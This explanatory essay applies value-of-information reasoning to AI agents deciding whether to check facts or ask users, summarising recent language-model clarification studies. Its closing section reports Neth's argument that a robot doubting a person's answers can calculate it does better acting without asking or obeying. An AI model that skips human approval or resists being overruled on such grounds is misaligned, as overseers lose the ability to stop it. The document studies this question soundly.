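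| 95% | Throw away | −3 | −2.35 | 0.65 |

Checking the date is most valuable at 11.8%, where the robot is least sure what to do, even though its uncertainty about the milk itself is greatest at 50%.

A check that can't change the action is worth nothing, even if it is informative. Suppose a sniff test detects 40% of spoiled cartons and never rejects a fresh one. If 20% of cartons are spoiled and this one smells fine, the chance that it is spoiled falls to 0.12/0.92, or 13%. That is still too high to serve the milk, so the robot throws the carton away whether or not it smells spoiled. A printed date is also imperfect, but if it identifies 90% of spoiled cartons and wrongly flags 5% of fresh ones, reading it is still worth 7.9 points.

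### Checking the milk or asking the person

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer described this kind of calculation in a 1961 textbook, and the best-known treatment is Ronald Howard's 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. Both works were about facts, such as what a rival will bid for a contract. In 2000 Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr applied the calculation to preferences. Their program starts with probabilities for what a person might want, asks the question with the highest value of information, and stops when the expected loss from a wrong recommendation is small enough. Two years later Craig Boutilier treated the whole series of questions as one decision problem, in which each question takes effort and the answers improve the final choice.

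The mathematics is the same for facts and preferences, but an agent still has to know whether to check a fact or ask about a preference. If everyone in the house hates spoiled milk, asking whether they mind it is worth nothing, and the robot should read the date. But some milk is only slightly sour and still safe, and some people don't mind that. Suppose serving the milk is worth −30 if it is sour and the person minds, and +10 otherwise. Throwing it away is still worth −3.

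| Chance that the milk is sour | Chance that the person minds | Best action without asking | Value of checking the milk | Value of asking the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | Serve | 2.3 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | Serve | 0 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 90% | Throw away | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 50% | Throw away | 1.3 | 6.5 |

In the first row, the robot is 90% sure about both the milk and the person. But if it learns that the person minds, it will still serve the milk, because the milk is probably fresh. If it learns that the milk is sour, it will throw it away. In all four rows, the robot should check the milk if it is fairly sure that the person minds, and ask the person if it is fairly sure that the milk is sour.

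The two questions also cost different people something. Reading a date takes the robot's time, while asking a question takes the user's attention.

### Putting a price on the user's attention

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, published in January, have a language model do this calculation before each question. The model first gives a probability to each thing the user might want or each fact that might be true. It then considers several questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. For each answer, it estimates how likely that answer is, how its probabilities would change, and how good its best action would then be. The net value of a question is

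average expected utility of the best action after the answer − expected utility of the best action now − cost of asking

If any question has a positive net value, the model asks the best one, updates its probabilities and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

Two of their tasks involve hidden facts. In one, the model has to identify an animal from a list of 100, for 1 point, and in the other it has to diagnose a patient from a list of 15 diseases, for 10 points. The other two tasks involve hidden preferences. In one, the model sees a user's last five flight choices and predicts the next, and in the other it shops for a product after the researchers removed details from the request.

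These are GPT-4.1's results on the two guessing tasks when each question lowers the score by 0.05 points. The scores correspond to ten animal games for every diagnosis.

| Method | Animals right | Diagnoses right | Questions per animal | Questions per diagnosis | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 1% | 6% | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Model decides when it is ready | 68% | 53% | 17.8 | 6.3 | 2.89 |
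| Ask until 90% confident | 59% | 65% | 8.5 | 6.5 | 7.84 |
| Always ask ten questions | 60% | 78% | 10 | 10 | 8.30 |
| Value of information | 74% | 78% | 11.5 | 8.0 | 9.07 |

A confidence threshold doesn't account for the stakes. In one diagnosis, the model was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, but it was wrong. The new method kept asking because a right answer was worth 10 points, and it correctly diagnosed constipation after 13 questions. In an animal game, the new method stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca with only 55% confidence, while the threshold method would have gone on to question 17.

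The new method didn't always score highest. When each question cost only 0.01, asking 20 questions about each animal and 10 about each patient scored 14.40, against 14.14 for the new method. In the shopping task with the higher cost, buying something without asking scored 0.54, against 0.52 for the new method. The new method's main practical benefit is that a developer doesn't have to choose a new threshold for each task and cost.

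The method did worst when the penalty for asking questions was high. In separate runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 1.38 at a penalty of 0.10 per question, while the best alternative scored 2.28. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities should not do worse on average than one that never asks, because it would ask only when the expected benefit outweighed the penalty. So unless the result was due to chance, the model must have overestimated what its questions would achieve. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

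The penalties were also made up. Dong and colleagues give every question the same penalty, though a tenth question is probably more annoying than a first. They call measuring real mental effort an open research problem.

### Acting first and being corrected

Someone who gets the wrong thing will often say so. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, published in September, count this as another way for an agent to learn. Their method, REVOIR, compares asking a question with the following:

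value of acting = expected worth of the action + expected worth of acting again after a correction − cost of the correction

The robot could put the carton on the table and let the person read the date. If the milk is spoiled and the person sends it back, the outcome is worth −5 (−3 for the wasted carton and −2 for the annoyance). If the person always notices spoiled milk, putting the carton on the table is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. Having the robot read the date first, with a penalty of 1, is worth 6.4, so the robot does better to act and rely on the person to correct it.

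But if the person notices spoiled milk only half the time, acting first is worth −2.5. The person would have to catch about 97% of the spoiled cartons for acting first to be better than checking. Corrections work well for mistakes people can see, but this report is mostly about facts they can't see, such as whether a painting that looks right is forged.

REVOIR has a language model propose several guesses about what the user means and score how well each fits the conversation. It then generates possible questions for the user, simulates the reply under each guess, and estimates how good its next answer would be. In the first test, users asked ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played the user and graded the final answers from 0 to 1.

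The next table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. REVOIR and a variant designed to reduce uncertainty, regardless of how much the answer improves, both used the setting that allowed the user to read and write the most without a penalty.

| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions and corrections, when allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
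| Model decides when to ask | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Reduce uncertainty | 9.1 | 0.54 | 10.2 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.55 | 3.9 | 0.56 |

The scores are close together, but REVOIR needed fewer interruptions once users could correct it, except under the tightest limit, where its total rose slightly from 1.9 to 2.2. The other two methods that asked questions needed more interruptions when users could correct them. REVOIR also still performed fairly well when a fifth of the simulated user's replies were unhelpful, such as "Just go with your best guess", which its model of the user did not account for.

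More reasoning did not substitute for asking. When GPT-5.4 mini could choose whether to ask, it asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer without considering whether it had understood the question.

With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering without asking a question first beat all the methods that asked questions, as long as the model used more than minimal reasoning. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from five film and television versions. Covering several possibilities is a sensible way to avoid a question if the user doesn't mind a longer answer, and the grading did not penalise length. A robot deciding what to do with one carton of milk can't cover several possibilities in this way.

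In the second test, a robot had to cook in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk". REVOIR, given examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences, about 6 points more than a robot that asked at every opportunity. A model that other researchers had trained to ask good questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

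Real people may not correct mistakes the way the simulated users did. In a small check, nine people read conversations from the first test, along with a note of what the user had meant, and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Six of those ten seemed satisfactory but conflicted with what the user meant. If people miss errors even when told the correct meaning, an agent that relies on their corrections will act too early.

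### Facts the calculation leaves out

A robot that doesn't know milk can spoil gives spoilage a probability of zero, so it calculates that reading the date is worth nothing. Underestimating the probability can have a similar effect. If the robot thinks 1% of cartons are spoiled when the true figure is 20%, it will decide that looking isn't worth a point. It will then serve every carton and lose an average of 12 points per carton, when looking would have gained it 6.4.

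In a comment on *Value of Information Four Examples*, a graduate student in operations research explains that decision analysis tends to assume a "small world", in which the model is complete and unbiased. The student thinks that for a choice like a career, finding the options is probably harder than choosing among them. The robots that asked about unsettled features had the same limitation, since they could ask only about features on their list. If an AI judge takes an empty entry in a record to mean that nothing has replaced a document, it will also see no reason to search further.

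The robot can partly guard against wrong probabilities by reading the next 20 dates anyway. If the 1% estimate were right, it would lose only 0.6 points overall. If 20% of cartons were spoiled, it would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. The calculation for a single carton leaves out this benefit because it doesn't include what the robot learns about later cartons.

It can also miss facts that are useful only together. For example, milk might be safe only if it is in date and has also stayed in the fridge, with an 80% chance of each. The milk is then safe 64% of the time, so without checking, the robot should throw it away. Confirming only one of these facts leaves a 20% risk, which is still too high, so neither check is worth anything by itself. But learning both is worth 0.64 × 13 = 8.3 points.

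Both language-model methods look only one question ahead, so they could give each of these questions a value of zero and never ask either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking several questions ahead, but the computation grows quickly because every answer opens up new questions. Howard's original example had a mild version of the same effect, in which knowing both a company's own costs and its rivals' lowest bid was worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values.

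The calculation also requires a decision. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, point out that interviewers often don't have one yet. A journalist may not know what the story is until someone mentions having worked at NASA. A language model could judge what is worth pursuing instead, but models disagree. De Lima and Yang had 11 open models assess the same 142 arguments for 71 different topics, and most of the correlations between pairs of models were between 0.2 and 0.6. Three models gave at least a 97% probability that an argument about multi-party systems was worth pursuing in a discussion of collectivism, while three others gave a probability near zero.

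Asking can also get the user's permission, which information alone can't provide. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help without waiting for instructions, separates an agent's guess that the user would agree to something from the user's permission. An assistant still has to ask before opening someone's medical records, even if it is 99% sure they would agree and would learn little by asking.

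### When free information is worth refusing

If looking at the date took no time or effort, the robot would have no reason not to look. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967, as Savage had in 1954. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson.

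For each action j and each possible result k of a check, let f(j, k) be the probability of that result times the expected utility of the action given that result. Then

sum over k of the largest f(j, k) ≥ largest over j of the sum over k of f(j, k)

On the left, the agent picks the best action for each result, while on the right it has to pick one action for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has seen the result can still choose the action it would have chosen without seeing it. In the milk example, the left side is 8 + (−0.6) = 7.4, from serving the fresh milk and throwing away the spoiled. The right side is −3, the larger of 8 − 20 = −12 for always serving and −2.4 − 0.6 = −3 for always throwing away.

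The two sides are equal only if the same action is best whatever the outcome, as with the sniff test. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to uncertain evidence, such as a smudged date.

Under the theorem, an agent that maximises expected utility can't expect to do worse by looking, as long as looking changes nothing except its beliefs. A particular piece of information may still not help, since even a correct reading of an unusual carton can mislead. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2015) discusses how the principle can conflict with having imprecise beliefs, for example when an agent thinks the chance of spoilage is somewhere between 5% and 30% and won't settle on a number.

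Sven Neth, a philosopher, raises a different problem. Good's proof assumes that the agent is certain it will react to the evidence correctly. In Neth, *Rational Aversion to Information*, Ann is about to bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased either way. She can see the first toss for free. If it lands heads, the right conclusion is that the second has a two-thirds chance of heads, and a small bet on heads is then worth 1/3 of a dollar on average. But Ann might overreact and become more than 90% sure of heads. She would then make a risky bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which is really worth −$2 on average. If ε is the chance that she overreacts, seeing the first toss is worth

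(1 − ε) × 1/3 − ε × 2

This is negative when ε is more than 1/7, or about 14%. Without seeing the toss, Ann would make no bet and lose nothing, so she should refuse to look. Neth uses the same reasoning to explain why teachers mark essays without seeing the names, and why investors might avoid checking their portfolios every day.

This is a serious concern for language models, since the AI judges that changed their verdicts when only the author's label changed were overreacting to free information. A developer who wants to know which of two answers is correct should probably hide the label, even though it is some evidence. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version of Good's theorem for their setting, but it assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly, and REVOIR relies on a language model's scores instead. They also note that an agent gains nothing from an answer that doesn't affect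 its choice, so a robot wastes time if it reads the date and then ignores it.

Better engineering may not remove the doubt entirely. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Neth points out that exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would know its own updating could fail.

That paper's main target is a 2017 argument by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that a robot unsure of a person's preferences will always let the person overrule it. In Neth's version, a robot called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so it is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first and obeys, and Alice always answers correctly, the average rises to 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But if she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking and obeying is worth

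40.5 − 41ε

When ε is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because obeying an answer is different from learning it. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and still do what it thought best, asking would never lower its expected utility. But that wouldn't reassure anyone who wanted Alice to be able to stop it. In Neth's example, a robot is fairly confident in a plan that would stop climate change but turn the sky permanently orange. Most people would want it to ask and obey, even if it calculated that their answer was more likely to be wrong than its plan.

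With the milk, the robot can often avoid this choice by asking a better question. It should mention the date, because someone half asleep may sincerely say yes to an old carton they think is fresh.
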